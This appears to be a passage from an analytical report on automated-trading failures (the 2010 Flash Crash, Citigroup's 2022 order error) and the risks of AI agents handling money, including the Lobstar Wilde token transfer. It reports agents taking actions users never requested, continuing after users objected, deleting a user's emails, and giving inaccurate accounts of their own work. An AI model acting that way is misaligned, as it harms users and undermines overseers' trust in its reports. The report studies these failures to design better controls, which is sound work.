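Trading in individual shares was most disrupted after the E-mini had begun to recover. Market-making firms had set their programs to pause after a sudden price move so that a person could assess the situation. On 6 May, price moves triggered many of these pauses at about the same time. Staff then had to judge whether the prices were real, whether their firm could bear the risk, and whether the exchanges would later cancel some trades and leave the firm with only one side of an offsetting pair. Some feared a catastrophe that they had not yet heard about. Many firms quoted worse prices or offered to trade smaller amounts, and a significant number withdrew from the market altogether.

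Each of those pauses was a reasonable precaution for the firm that used it, but together they left hundreds of stocks without buyers. Customers' orders to sell at the best available price then matched with whatever bids were left. Sometimes these were stub quotes, placeholders at absurd prices that dealers posted only because the rules required them to quote something. Shares in Accenture, a consulting company, fell from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, while someone bought Apple at almost $100,000 a share.

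Many of the victims were small investors with stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell once a share falls to a chosen price. These orders are meant to limit losses, but like the mutual fund's program, they commonly set no minimum sale price.

After the close, the exchanges and FINRA agreed to cancel all trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 p.m., which covered over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities. Under this cut-off, an investor who had sold a $40 share for $16 got it back, but one who had sold for $17 did not. Firms told regulators that uncertainty about where the cut-off would fall had made them less willing to trade during the crash. Regulators responded with the fixed cancellation rules that later worked against Knight.

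The United States already had market-wide circuit breakers in 2010, but the fall was not large enough to trigger them. In June the SEC approved a five-minute trading pause for any single share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. It later replaced these pauses with price bands outside which a share cannot trade. Since 2013 the market-wide rule has paused all US share trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, again at 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Falls in March 2020 triggered the 7% pause four times, and the 2010 crash would have triggered it too.

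### The dispute over causes

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange objected to the emphasis on a single customer. In its reply, quoted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), the exchange called the sale legitimate hedging. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the order was running.

Those percentages are correct but don't settle much, because total volume included many contracts that the same traders passed back and forth. It is more useful to compare the program's sales with the trades of people who wanted to end the day owning more or less than before. In the crucial 13 minutes, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than long-term buyers bought, and the program sold 35,000, which is more than the entire difference. This doesn't prove that the market would have stayed calm without the program, since others were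 also selling and some buyers bought only because prices had dropped.

Nanex, a market data company, disputed the report on different grounds. It argued that the fund's program only offered contracts and waited for buyers, and never sent orders that would trade at once. If so, the program could hardly have driven the price down. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen obtained the fund's trading records and found otherwise. Kirilenko and colleagues report that about half of the orders were market orders, which trade immediately at the best price available.

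Menkveld and Yueshen's own paper, also called *The Flash Crash*, puts more weight on the link between markets. Normally a large seller in one market can reach buyers in all of them, because arbitrageurs buy in that market and sell in the others. Their evidence suggests that this link broke, so the seller could reach only the buyers in the E-mini market and the sale became very costly. According to an INSEAD Knowledge article on the research, the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash.

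Many people blamed high-frequency traders for the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues identified 16 such accounts among more than 15,000 that traded the E-mini that day. They compared how the accounts' holdings moved with prices, second by second, on 6 May and on the three days before, and found that this relationship did not change significantly as prices fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, they concluded that these firms had not caused the crash but had made it worse by taking the last contracts at each price just ahead of slower traders. In the version published in 2017, they drew no conclusion about causes from that comparison, because prices and holdings affect each other.

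In 2015 the US government named a new suspect, Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded from London. He was a spoofer, someone who places large orders he intends to cancel, so that other traders will see heavy selling and react. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the market and moved them whenever the price came near. On 6 May it modified them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded. The orders were worth $170 million to $200 million and made up 20–29% of all waiting sell orders.

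Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders. In January 2020 a judge gave him a year of home detention, sparing him further time in prison because he had helped the government find other cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

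Sarao was clearly guilty of spoofing, but his part in the crash is doubtful. He cancelled the layered orders at 2:40 p.m., about a minute before the steepest fall. Aldrich and colleagues examined the order book at millisecond intervals and found that large orders far from the current price had almost no effect on later price movements. They thought it "highly unlikely" that Sarao had caused the crash, and found the joint report's explanation consistent with the data. They also warned that nobody can rerun the day, and that some program may have been monitoring the market for exactly the kind of orders he placed.

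The best-supported explanation for the crash is still that a large sale with no price limit entered a market already short of buyers. If this is right, the crash could have happened without an attacker, and most of the programs involved worked as designed.

### Forced selling in crypto markets, 10 October 2025

Many cryptocurrency exchanges let customers trade with borrowed money, and they protect the loan by automatically selling a customer's holding when the price falls too far. The programs that make these sales, called liquidations, act with even less delay than the fund's program. A trader who puts up $1,000 and borrows $9,000 to buy $10,000 of bitcoin loses the whole stake if the price drops 10%, so the exchange sells a little before then.

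The sale itself lowers the price, which can bring the next trader to the limit even if nobody in the chain has changed their mind about what bitcoin is worth. For example, if the market falls 10% on bad news, everyone who borrowed nine-tenths of the purchase price loses their whole stake. If selling their holdings lowers the price another 3%, those who borrowed seven-eighths are wiped out too, because their stake disappears at 12.5%.

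On 10 October 2025, President Donald Trump threatened an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Cryptocurrency prices plunged, and exchanges liquidated more than $19 billion of positions within a day, the largest total on record according to the data company CoinGlass. That sum is the notional value, which includes borrowed money, so the traders' own losses were smaller. These exchanges operate around the clock in many countries, and no common circuit breaker covers them.

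In both 2010 and 2025, a program kept selling in response to conditions that its own sales had helped create. Those conditions were trading volume in 2010 and price in 2025.

### Would language-model agents herd?

Regulators now worry that large numbers of AI agents could do the same. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said at a central bankers' conference in Portugal on 30 June 2026 that agents could make a market's swings larger when it is under strain if they respond in similar ways to the same prompts or events. She added that the danger grows if their objectives drift from the ones they were given. Trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but she thought that "could change quickly" (Breeden (2026), in *Agents of change*).

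The arithmetic explains why similarity matters so much. Take a million customers, each with an agent that may trade no more than $1,000 at a time. If every agent decides independently and is as likely to buy as to sell, most of the orders cancel out, and the typical imbalance is:

$1,000 × √1,000,000 = $1 million

If all of them read the same headline and sell, the imbalance is:

$1,000 × 1,000,000 = $1 billion

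That is a thousand times as much, from agents with the same spending limit. Even if only one agent in twenty sells on the headline and the rest decide independently, net selling comes to about $50 million, close to the $58 million of buy orders left in the E-mini at the worst moment of the 2010 crash. A market in normal condition could easily absorb that amount. The limit on each account protects its owner, but nobody has set a limit on the agents' combined selling.

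Experimental evidence on whether AI traders herd is mixed. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve economists Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee repeated classic laboratory studies of herding with language models as the traders. Each trader got a private hint about an asset's value and could see which way the market had moved. The models relied mainly on their own hints and followed the crowd less than people had, but they could be led to herd when explicitly told to make the most profit.

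In *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025), Thomas Henning and colleagues had language models play a trading experiment famous for producing bubbles, in which human players bid an asset far above a value they all know. Some markets used copies of one model and others used a mixture. The models mostly traded near the true value, and their strategies varied less than people's.

Traders can herd by copying one another or by reacting to the same information in the same way. The Federal Reserve experiment mainly tested copying, but agents that never observe one another can still all sell at once. Reacting alike helps when the correct price is known, as in Henning's experiment, and does harm when all the agents misread the same report.

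Agents' instructions may affect how alike they behave as much as the choice of model does. Alejandro Lopez-Lira's *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (2025) describes a simulated stock market with a working order book, in which language models were prompted to act as value investors, trend followers or dealers. The models kept to their roles, and the market showed both bubbles and sensible price changes. If a million customers picked "protect my savings" from the same menu, their agents would therefore be less varied than if each customer wrote their own instructions.

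None of these simulations closely resembles a real market under stress, with borrowed money and several exchanges. The Bank of England is working on better ones with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, in part to learn which features of an agent's design lead to herding. Its Financial Policy Committee judged on 1 April 2026 that firms had not yet used agents in ways that threatened the whole financial system, but warned that the risk could rise rapidly (Bruce, 2026, *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*).

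### Is this a new problem?

One reply is that markets have faced this problem for years. In 2010, dealers' programs from many competing firms stopped at about the same time because each firm had guarded against the same danger in much the same way. Markets have also acted on false reports before. In 2013, US shares dropped briefly after hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and announced explosions at the White House. On this view, AI agents are one more kind of trading software, and pre-trade controls at the broker and pauses at the exchange apply to them as they do to existing programs.

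The reply is right that an exchange's pause works the same way whether the orders come from a fixed rule or a language model. Agents' slower pace also spreads out their orders and gives other buyers a chance to arrive.

It is less convincing about who would be trading and how alike they would be. Professional firms in 2010 wrote their own programs and kept them secret, but a handful of companies supply the leading language models, and one update could change the behaviour of every agent running on a given model overnight. Some retail brokers now let a customer's agent place orders, so people with no trading desk or risk manager can take part. A firm can work out what a fixed rule such as "sell 9% of volume" will do in a falling market, as in the table above, but no one can do that for a million agents given a vague instruction to be careful.

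### Stopping many agents at once

Breeden doubted that a person could realistically approve every action an agent takes. She raised the possibility of guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

A circuit breaker halts trading for everyone, so nobody has to sell after the buyers have left. A kill switch for AI agents alone would stop those selling as prices fall, but also any buying at the low prices. Something similar happened in the second half of the 2010 crash, when firms paused trading separately and left shares without buyers. If agents had become a large part of the market, switching them all off could leave few buyers or sellers.

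Kirilenko and colleagues favoured short pauses for the whole market, followed by an auction to bring buyers and sellers back together. A pause coincided with the recovery in 2010, and may have helped cause it, but most of the traders then were programs that could adjust in five seconds. A language-model agent may need longer than that to reread the news, and a thousand copies of it may reach the same conclusion again. A pause helps only if something changes before it ends, for example if someone corrects a false report, a person reviews the trades, or a buyer arrives who disagrees with the sellers.

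An exchange also has to choose a threshold for halting trade. If it is too low, ordinary bad days will keep interrupting trade, but if it is too high, a sudden fall can do its damage before the halt, as happened in 2010. The same problem arose in Europe on 2 May 2022, when a Citigroup trader's mistaken order sent share prices down within minutes.

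## Citigroup, 2 May 2022: a number typed in the wrong field

On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. The trader clicked through two warning screens before any shares were sold, and could have stopped the order at either one. Automatic limits immediately cancelled more than half of the order, and other safeguards later suspended most of the rest. Citigroup still sold $1.4 billion of shares in 14 minutes and lost $48 million.

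Two British regulators investigated. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees how firms behave in markets, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the safety of banks and large investment firms. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) traces the order through the bank's controls. The PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) also covers four years of earlier problems with Citigroup's trading controls.

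### How $58 million became $444 billion

The trader's desk traded contracts whose value follows a share index. That morning Citigroup received a request to sell a large number of futures on a world share index, and the trader set out to offset part of the bank's risk by selling the index's European shares. A spreadsheet tool that calculated how much of each share to sell was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly into the desk's order management system, PTE.

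PTE had one box for an order's value in dollars and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units box. One unit was worth $7,684.40, so the order came to:

58,000,000 × $7,684.40 ≈ $446 billion

The regulators put the total at $444 billion, over 7,600 times the intended amount. It covered a basket (a collection of stocks) of 349 stocks in 13 countries.

The trader did check the size. A field on the screen normally showed the basket's value, which PTE calculated by multiplying the number of units by a price from an outside data feed. The feed was down that morning, and PTE used a price of −1 instead of showing an error, so the field read −58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and went ahead. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not look at them.

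### From the warning screen to the market

PTE's hard blocks cancelled any order for a single stock above $2 billion or 200 million shares. Its soft blocks, which the trader could override, covered smaller orders. The FCA's figures show what happened to the basket at each stage:

| Stage | Stock orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
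| Sent on by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by the selling system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Reached the selling algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still live when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

The selling system, CitiSmart, rejected seven orders because data was missing or the market was closed. It was to sell the rest gradually over the day, in slices based on how much of each stock usually traded at that time of day. Because it used past volume, its own sales could not make it sell faster, as happened with the fund's program in 2010. But each slice was a fraction of an order thousands of times too large, so Citigroup sold on average $58 million of shares, the entire intended trade, every 34 seconds.

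Within five minutes, an index of European shares outside the UK was just over 4% below its previous close. The regulators said only that the sale coincided with the fall, though the timing makes a connection very likely. CitiSmart meanwhile suspended 242 of the orders, mostly because they were generating messages too quickly.

At 09:07 the trader opened a risk report to check a junior colleague's booking. It should have shown the desk $1.075 billion long, meaning it would gain if prices rose. Instead the desk was $800 million short, and the short position was growing quickly. The trader found the mistake and, after several attempts, cancelled the basket at 09:10:30.

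The loss was about 3.4% of the shares sold:

$1.4 billion × 0.034 ≈ $48 million

### 711 warnings in one window

After the trader entered the basket, PTE opened a window that listed 711 warnings but showed only 18 lines at a time. The window mixed 65 messages about hard blocks with 646 about soft ones, and offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". The trader chose to override without scrolling down.

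One of the soft blocks applied to the whole basket and had a threshold of $100 million. It should have displayed the basket's total value, but it also needed the missing price data. Its message, at the bottom of the list, read that the value "cannot be found".

PTE then displayed a final confirmation window with the number of remaining orders, 291, and their correct total value, about $196 billion. The trader clicked "OK". The first window had appeared at 08:56, and orders began to reach CitiSmart at 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on the two windows together.

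By then the trader had already checked the order against a figure that seemed right, which may have made the confirmation look like a formality. Past experience would also have encouraged the trader to see it that way. In November 2020 a trader on the same desk closed a similar window without acting on its warning, and a small loss followed. That trader explained that the window appeared often because of problems with data and price limits. Three months earlier, auditors had reported that nobody was checking the overrides of soft blocks in a neighbouring share-trading business, which also used PTE.

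*The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design*, by the law firm Linklaters, suggests that the window may have trained traders to dismiss warnings, since a single click cleared them all. Knight's staff had left their warning emails unread, but here the warnings interrupted the person who could act on them and still didn't prevent the mistaken trade.

Other staff also had a chance to notice the error. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave. Eight minutes before the trade, a desk that usually looked after outside clients' orders had taken over. In six seconds, its monitoring screen received 284 alerts about orders above $25 million, all visibly linked to the same trader. As the market fell, the desk phoned colleagues and searched the news for the cause, but did not connect the fall with the alerts or pass them on.

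A separate control team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts. The team emailed the covering desk 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, got no reply and followed up four hours later.

A call to the trader after two minutes could have cut the loss to about $7 million, assuming sales and losses built up evenly.

### The limit that New York already had

A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the order before the bank sold any shares. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had used one since May 2013, with a threshold of $4 billion by 2022, but the bank had never extended it to London.

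That threshold was 69 times the London trader's intended trade, so it would have interrupted very little ordinary business. A loose limit can still catch a confusion between dollars and units, because the error is so large, but it is much less useful against smaller mistakes. If the trader had added a zero to the intended amount, the basket would have been worth $580 million, which was under the limit.

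London's $2 billion limit applied to each stock separately. The intended basket averaged only about $166,000 per stock, so an order could be roughly 12,000 times the average and still get through. Even a much lower per-stock limit cannot control the total, since 349 orders under a $250 million limit could still add up to $87 billion.

Another of the bank's hard blocks cancelled any order larger than 95% of a stock's average daily trading. It applied to orders that traders sent directly to an exchange, but not to those that went through CitiSmart's algorithms. According to the FCA, it would have cancelled every order in the basket.

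Citigroup had also loosened a CitiSmart control that paused sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed it for more than two years. On the day of the error, the control suspended only eight orders. The PRA found that traders using another system had changed a limit on the size of price quotes about 985 times in 14 months without the required approval.

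By 13 May, 11 days after the error, Citigroup had added a $4 billion limit on baskets and the missing limit on daily trading volume, cut the limit per stock to $250 million, and returned the price control to 5%.

In May 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, after 30% discounts for settling. Together the fines exceeded the trading loss, whereas Knight's penalty had been less than 3% of its loss. The PRA's fine was its first under its algorithmic trading rules, according to the barristers' chambers 11KBW (2024).

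### How much the working controls prevented

Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket. The hard blocks removed 56% of its value without anyone having to understand the error, and gradual selling gave the trader time to find and cancel the rest. If the trader had chosen to sell everything immediately, cancelling after 14 minutes would have achieved little.

But the percentages overstate how well the controls worked. The market could never have absorbed $444 billion of sales near normal prices, since every order was close to or above a full day's usual trading in its stock. The $24.6 billion of orders still live when the trader cancelled is a better measure of the remaining danger, and it was more than 17 times what Citigroup had sold. The trader found these orders by chance while checking something else.

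### How carefully people approve an agent's actions

Many AI agents ask their owners to approve purchases, messages or commands. The owner is then in the same position as the Citigroup trader at the final confirmation, except that the agent has filled in the form.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by Claude's developer Anthropic, reports a large test of such approvals. Through a research firm, the company hired 1,053 people for what they thought was a coding study. They worked with an agent that asked permission before running commands. Partway through, one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 people (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

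The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so the rate is probably higher for people protecting their own money. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, because it was promoting an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But its figures on ordinary use are consistent with the result. Users approved 97% of requests for individual actions, most of which were presumably harmless, but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. People seem to engage more with a plan than with repeated requests to run commands.

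*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a smaller experiment that included spending. In it, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had requested. One group of 34 had to approve every action and let through 40% of the unrequested ones. Eleven of them approved a $25 airport lounge pass, and 12 approved $12 of travel insurance. They spent about eight seconds on each decision.

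Another group first wrote general rules for which kinds of action the assistant could take freely, which it had to ask about, and which it could never take. Of 35 people, 31 required it to ask before spending money. When it asked, 19 of the 31 approved the lounge pass and 19 approved the insurance. People reported feeling in control under every arrangement, including this one, which blocked the fewest unrequested actions.

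Some of these approvals may have been deliberate. The money wasn't real, and a traveller might be glad of a lounge pass they had forgotten to request. The experiment shows that asking users for approval does not keep an agent to its original task, but it can't show how many people failed to read the question.

Errors are especially hard to catch when they seem to pass a check. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose code sometimes contained a planted fault. In some tasks the faulty code passed the automatic tests, much as the trader's basket matched the expected 58 million. Participants missed the fault in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. They readily noticed faults that made the tests fail.

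A visible failure may have made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught half of the hidden faults in the task right after a visible failure, but only one in 11 when a correct task came in between. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

### When a confirmation screen catches an error

A confirmation can help only if it contains information that would reveal the mistake. The trader's first check repeated the number just typed, with a minus sign. An AI agent's summary of its own work can have the same weakness. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes a grocery test in which an agent reported adding items that were missing from the basket when it finished. A screen based on that summary would have asked the user to approve buying items that were not in the basket. The item, quantity and total shown for approval should therefore come from the shop's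 checkout or the payment system.

The correct figure also needs something to compare it with. The $196 billion total was on the trader's screen, but the intended $58 million was not beside it. For the office manager whose agent orders 40 pallets of paper instead of 40 boxes, an invented screen might look like this:

```
Copy paper, 40 pallets              $64,000
Your last 12 paper orders    $1,200 to $1,900
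Returns                  none after dispatch

              [Cancel]   [Approve]
```

The second line makes the error obvious even to someone who doesn't know how much paper fits on a pallet. The third shows whether the manager will have another chance to fix it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software workers and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they also recommend making it clearer whether an action can be undone. Most approval requests in current products give much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical request is a raw command on a single line.

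Such screens also have to appear rarely enough that people keep reading them. People who see too many may turn them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking.

This is a problem for shopping agents, because people say they want to be asked. Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, asked 15 people how far an agent should go in various shopping situations, and most of the judgments were "confirm first". A compromise is to ask only about unusual purchases. In Forter's count, 4% of agent orders were over $1,000, so asking only above that amount would mean one request per 25 orders. Smaller purchases would need a hard cap on their total, since nobody would check them individually.

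An approval also affects who is blamed. A signed record of consent, like those Google's AP2 protocol can produce, proves that a user agreed to a purchase, but not that they read the details.

### Time to cancel

Citigroup's order executed gradually, so the trader could still cancel most of it after approving it. Many agents' actions take effect too quickly for that. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of incidents involving AI agents, describes cases in which an agent finished something consequential before anyone could reasonably react. It also reports 42 cases in which people tried to intervene and failed. In 25 of them, the agent kept making the mistake or made it worse after the user objected. The Citigroup trader also needed several attempts to cancel, and at the average rate each extra minute meant another $100 million of sales. A cancel button therefore has to act directly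 on the payment system, without relying on the agent to stop.

For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel. Irreversible payments need a longer delay or a small test payment first. The importer whose agent sent $200,000 to an abandoned cryptocurrency wallet could have limited the loss to $20 by having the agent send that amount first and wait for the supplier to confirm receipt.

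## Lobstar Wilde, February 2026: an agent that gave away its tokens

In February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a language-model agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet, meant to give a stranger on X about $300 worth of a token but sent its entire holding, worth as much as $450,000 on paper. The stranger had told it an unlikely sob story but had not hacked it or planted hidden instructions. The mistake was comparable to those behind Knight's loss, which was caused by fixed code, and Citigroup's, which was caused by a person at a keyboard.

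Nik Pash, the OpenAI employee who owned the agent, gave the fullest account of what went wrong, writing as pashpashpash in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*.

### A wallet, a habit and a crash

Pash built the agent with OpenClaw, an open-source harness. On 20 February he gave it an account on X and a wallet containing $50,000 of SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency. He told it to turn the money into $1 million and to make no mistakes, according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*. He thought developers should shape an agent's desires instead of telling it what not to do. In describing the agent, he mentions no cap on the size of a transfer.

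Strangers soon created a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that people trade mostly as a joke or a gamble, and named it LOBSTAR after the agent. They put 5% of the supply, about 52 million tokens, in its wallet and arranged for the agent to receive fees whenever anyone traded the coin.

As it read books, the agent updated a file describing its own personality. After it read Georges Bataille's *The Accursed Share*, which argues that surplus wealth must be squandered, it developed a habit of giving tokens to people who begged for money in its replies. It would buy a few hundred dollars of LOBSTAR, send the tokens to the person and post a mocking comment. This did little to advance the goal of $1 million.

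On Sunday 22 February, Pash found that the agent had done nothing for over six hours. He could not repair the session, so he started a new one and told the agent to catch up by reading their old conversations. Within minutes it was again searching X for people begging for money. A user called "treasure David" wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL, about $320, for treatment. The agent bought roughly $300 of LOBSTAR and then checked its balance, which was 52 million tokens. It mistook the entire balance for the purchase it had just made and sent it all to the user.

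### Three layers of memory

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to send it everything it needs each time. OpenClaw draws this information from three stores.

| Layer | What it holds | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Recent messages, tool calls and results, also saved in a transcript file | Gone from the model's view |
| Workspace files | Notes on personality, tools and long-term facts, loaded at the start of each session | Loaded as usual |
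| Search index | A way to look up those notes by meaning | Could find only what the notes contained |

OpenClaw's documentation page *Memory* (2026) says that the model only "remembers" what is saved to disk. The agent had never saved a note about its 52 million tokens. Pash explained that "it didn't seem like the kind of thing you write down".

OpenClaw has a safeguard against this kind of forgetting. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, the harness replaces the older messages with a summary. This is called compaction. Just before compaction, the harness silently prompts the model to save anything important to a file, a step called the memory flush.

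The flush starts when a conversation approaches the length limit, but this conversation failed for another reason. One tool call had a name longer than the 200 characters the model's provider allowed. The harness resends the conversation with each request, so every later request contained that name, and the provider rejected it before the model could read it. Pash tried to start compaction by hand, but that failed too because the model has to write the summary and could no longer receive the text. Pash could only start a new session, which did not trigger a flush. A newer version of OpenClaw had apparently fixed the bug, but Pash had not installed it.

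Even a working flush might not have helped, because the model would still have had to decide that the balance was worth saving. In a guide to OpenClaw's memory, VelvetShark writes that the most common kind of forgetting happens when the agent never wrote the fact down. VelvetShark includes in this category a well-known incident from the same year, in which an OpenClaw agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta.

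Agents also lose their conversations without crashing. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, sessions reset daily, at 4 a.m. by default, and the next message opens a new one. An owner who lets an agent handle money should therefore expect it to start some mornings with its instructions but without the previous day's activity in its context.

It is less clear why the agent recovered its habit from the old transcripts but not its holdings. Pash writes that the knowledge of the 52 million tokens existed only in the dead session, yet he also describes the agent reading transcripts of earlier sessions, which may have included the balance. A gift of tokens might appear only once, in a tool's output, so a quick reading would easily miss it while still picking up a habit that appears repeatedly.

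### One balance check instead of two

The figure of 52 million was correct and up to date, but the agent wrongly assumed that all the tokens came from its latest purchase. It had no earlier reading to compare the figure with. Knight's accident in 2011 was different because a trading desk had set prices from old test data.

To find out how much it has bought, an agent can subtract the balance before the purchase from the balance after it. The transaction that Lobstar Wilde showed on X valued the transfer at $441,788, as reported by Godbole (2026), in *AI bot's tipping blunder hands $450,000 memecoin pile*. At that price, about $0.0084 a token, $300 buys roughly 36,000 tokens. The sum would have looked something like this:

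```
Balance after the purchase       52,439,000
Balance before the purchase      52,403,000
                                 ----------
Bought                               36,000
```

Checking the balance only after the purchase gives the right amount if the wallet held none of the token beforehand, and the agent apparently believed it held none. It would be more reliable to take the amount from the purchase record, which shows how many tokens arrived.

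The agent also had enough information to be suspicious. It had just spent $300, and if that had bought 52 million tokens, each would have cost about a 1,500th of the market price. Unlike the Citigroup trader, whose screen showed the expected number, Lobstar Wilde went ahead despite a large discrepancy.

A better memory would have prevented this error, but memory is an unreliable place to store a wallet balance. Every trade changes the balance, and anyone can send tokens to a public wallet without telling its owner, so a figure noted on Friday could have been wrong by Sunday. The blockchain always has the current balance, and the harness could look it up before each purchase and pass it to the model.

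### Was it a misplaced decimal point?

A different explanation spread on X within hours. ForkLog (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, attributes it to a user called Branch. Branch suggested that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens, worth about 4 SOL, but misread a number from a trading interface and sent 52.439 million. Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* reported this version as fact.

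The decimal-error theory does not easily explain why the transfer emptied the wallet. A slip of three decimal places would do that only if the wallet held exactly a thousand times the intended gift. Pash's explanation does not depend on that coincidence, because an agent that mistakes its whole balance for its latest purchase will always send everything. The figure of 52,439 may simply be the actual transfer divided by a thousand.

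The prices also fit badly, though this is weaker evidence. At the value shown on the transaction, 52,439 tokens were worth about $440, more than the intended gift of $300 to $320. But some reports valued the whole transfer at $250,000, which would make 52,439 tokens, a thousandth of it, worth $250. The token's price was moving fast, so 52,439 tokens may well have been worth 4 SOL at some point that weekend.

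Blockchain software often returns amounts in a token's smallest unit. Solana tokens most commonly have six or nine decimal places, so a program that failed to convert these amounts would usually be wrong by a factor of a million or a billion rather than a thousand.

The public database of AI incidents run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development gives a third version of events. Its AI-generated summary, *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Transfers Entire Crypto Holdings Due to Misinterpretation*, blames the agent for misinterpreting the request. By Pash's account, the agent understood the request well enough but misread its own wallet, so clearer instructions would not have prevented the transfer.

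The agent's own explanation is no more reliable. It posted that it had tried to send "four dollars", but the man had asked for four SOL, which was worth about eighty times as much.

### What the blockchain can settle

Some X users thought Pash had staged the incident to promote the token. He had a motive, because his agent's wallet earned fees on every trade. SolanaFloor reports about $42 million of trading in the token within 24 hours. One user, quoted by Godbole, pointed out that the recipient had sold quickly and moved the money to another wallet that already held $50,000.

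The blockchain records which address sent the tokens, how many, when, and where they went next, so anyone can check that the transfer happened and that the recipient sold. It does not record who owns an address. If investigators traced the recipient's wallet and Pash's to the same account at an exchange, that would be strong evidence of a stunt. Failing to find such a link would prove little, since a friend could have helped. The second wallet's $50,000 is weak evidence either way, because many memecoin traders have more than one wallet.

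The blockchain also does not record why the agent sent the tokens. That information is in the agent's transcripts, which were on a system Pash controlled. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to make such logs more trustworthy. Each time an agent uses a tool, the harness computes a short code, or hash, from the log so far, signs it and sends it to the user. It also periodically posts the hashes to a blockchain. If anyone later edits the log, it will no longer match the hashes. This check would not reveal that an owner had told the agent in advance to make the mistake.

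Pash's account is the more likely one. It identifies a specific program fault, explains why the agent sent its entire holding, and doesn't seem self-serving, since it makes Pash look careless. The account isn't proven, but the risk it describes is real either way, because the documentation confirms that an OpenClaw agent can lose its conversation and keep its notes.

### How much did the mistake cost?

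Reports of the loss range from $250,000 to $450,000. These are paper values, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest price. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, according to SolanaFloor.

The gap comes from how thinly the token traded. Coins like this usually trade through a pool, which holds some tokens and some money and sets the price by the ratio between them. Each sale adds tokens and removes money, so the next token fetches less. In the simplest kind of pool, ignoring fees:

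money received = paper value ÷ (1 + tokens sold ÷ tokens in the pool)

For tokens with a paper value of $441,788 to sell for $40,000, the pool would have to hold only about $44,000 in money and about a tenth as many tokens as were sold. These figures are rough, because the sale may have gone through several pools while other people were trading. But Pash could hardly have got much more by selling the tokens just as quickly. He had paid nothing for them, so a fair estimate of his loss that day is the roughly $40,000 they could have brought in, plus the $300 purchase.

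Jokes about the blunder then brought in new traders, and Pash writes that within an hour the token's total market value had passed its earlier level. By the end of the day his agent's wallet held over $300,000, six times what he had put in. Some of that money would probably have come anyway, since the token was already earning fees.

The money for this recovery came from other people's trades. DexPaprika's *Lobstar/SOL Pool* listed a Lobstar token, probably the same one, at about $0.0005 in June. If it was the same token, anyone who bought at the price Godbole reported on the day after the transfer and still held it in June had lost 95% of their money. An importer whose agent pays the wrong supplier cannot count on an audience to replace the money.

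### Which control would have stopped it

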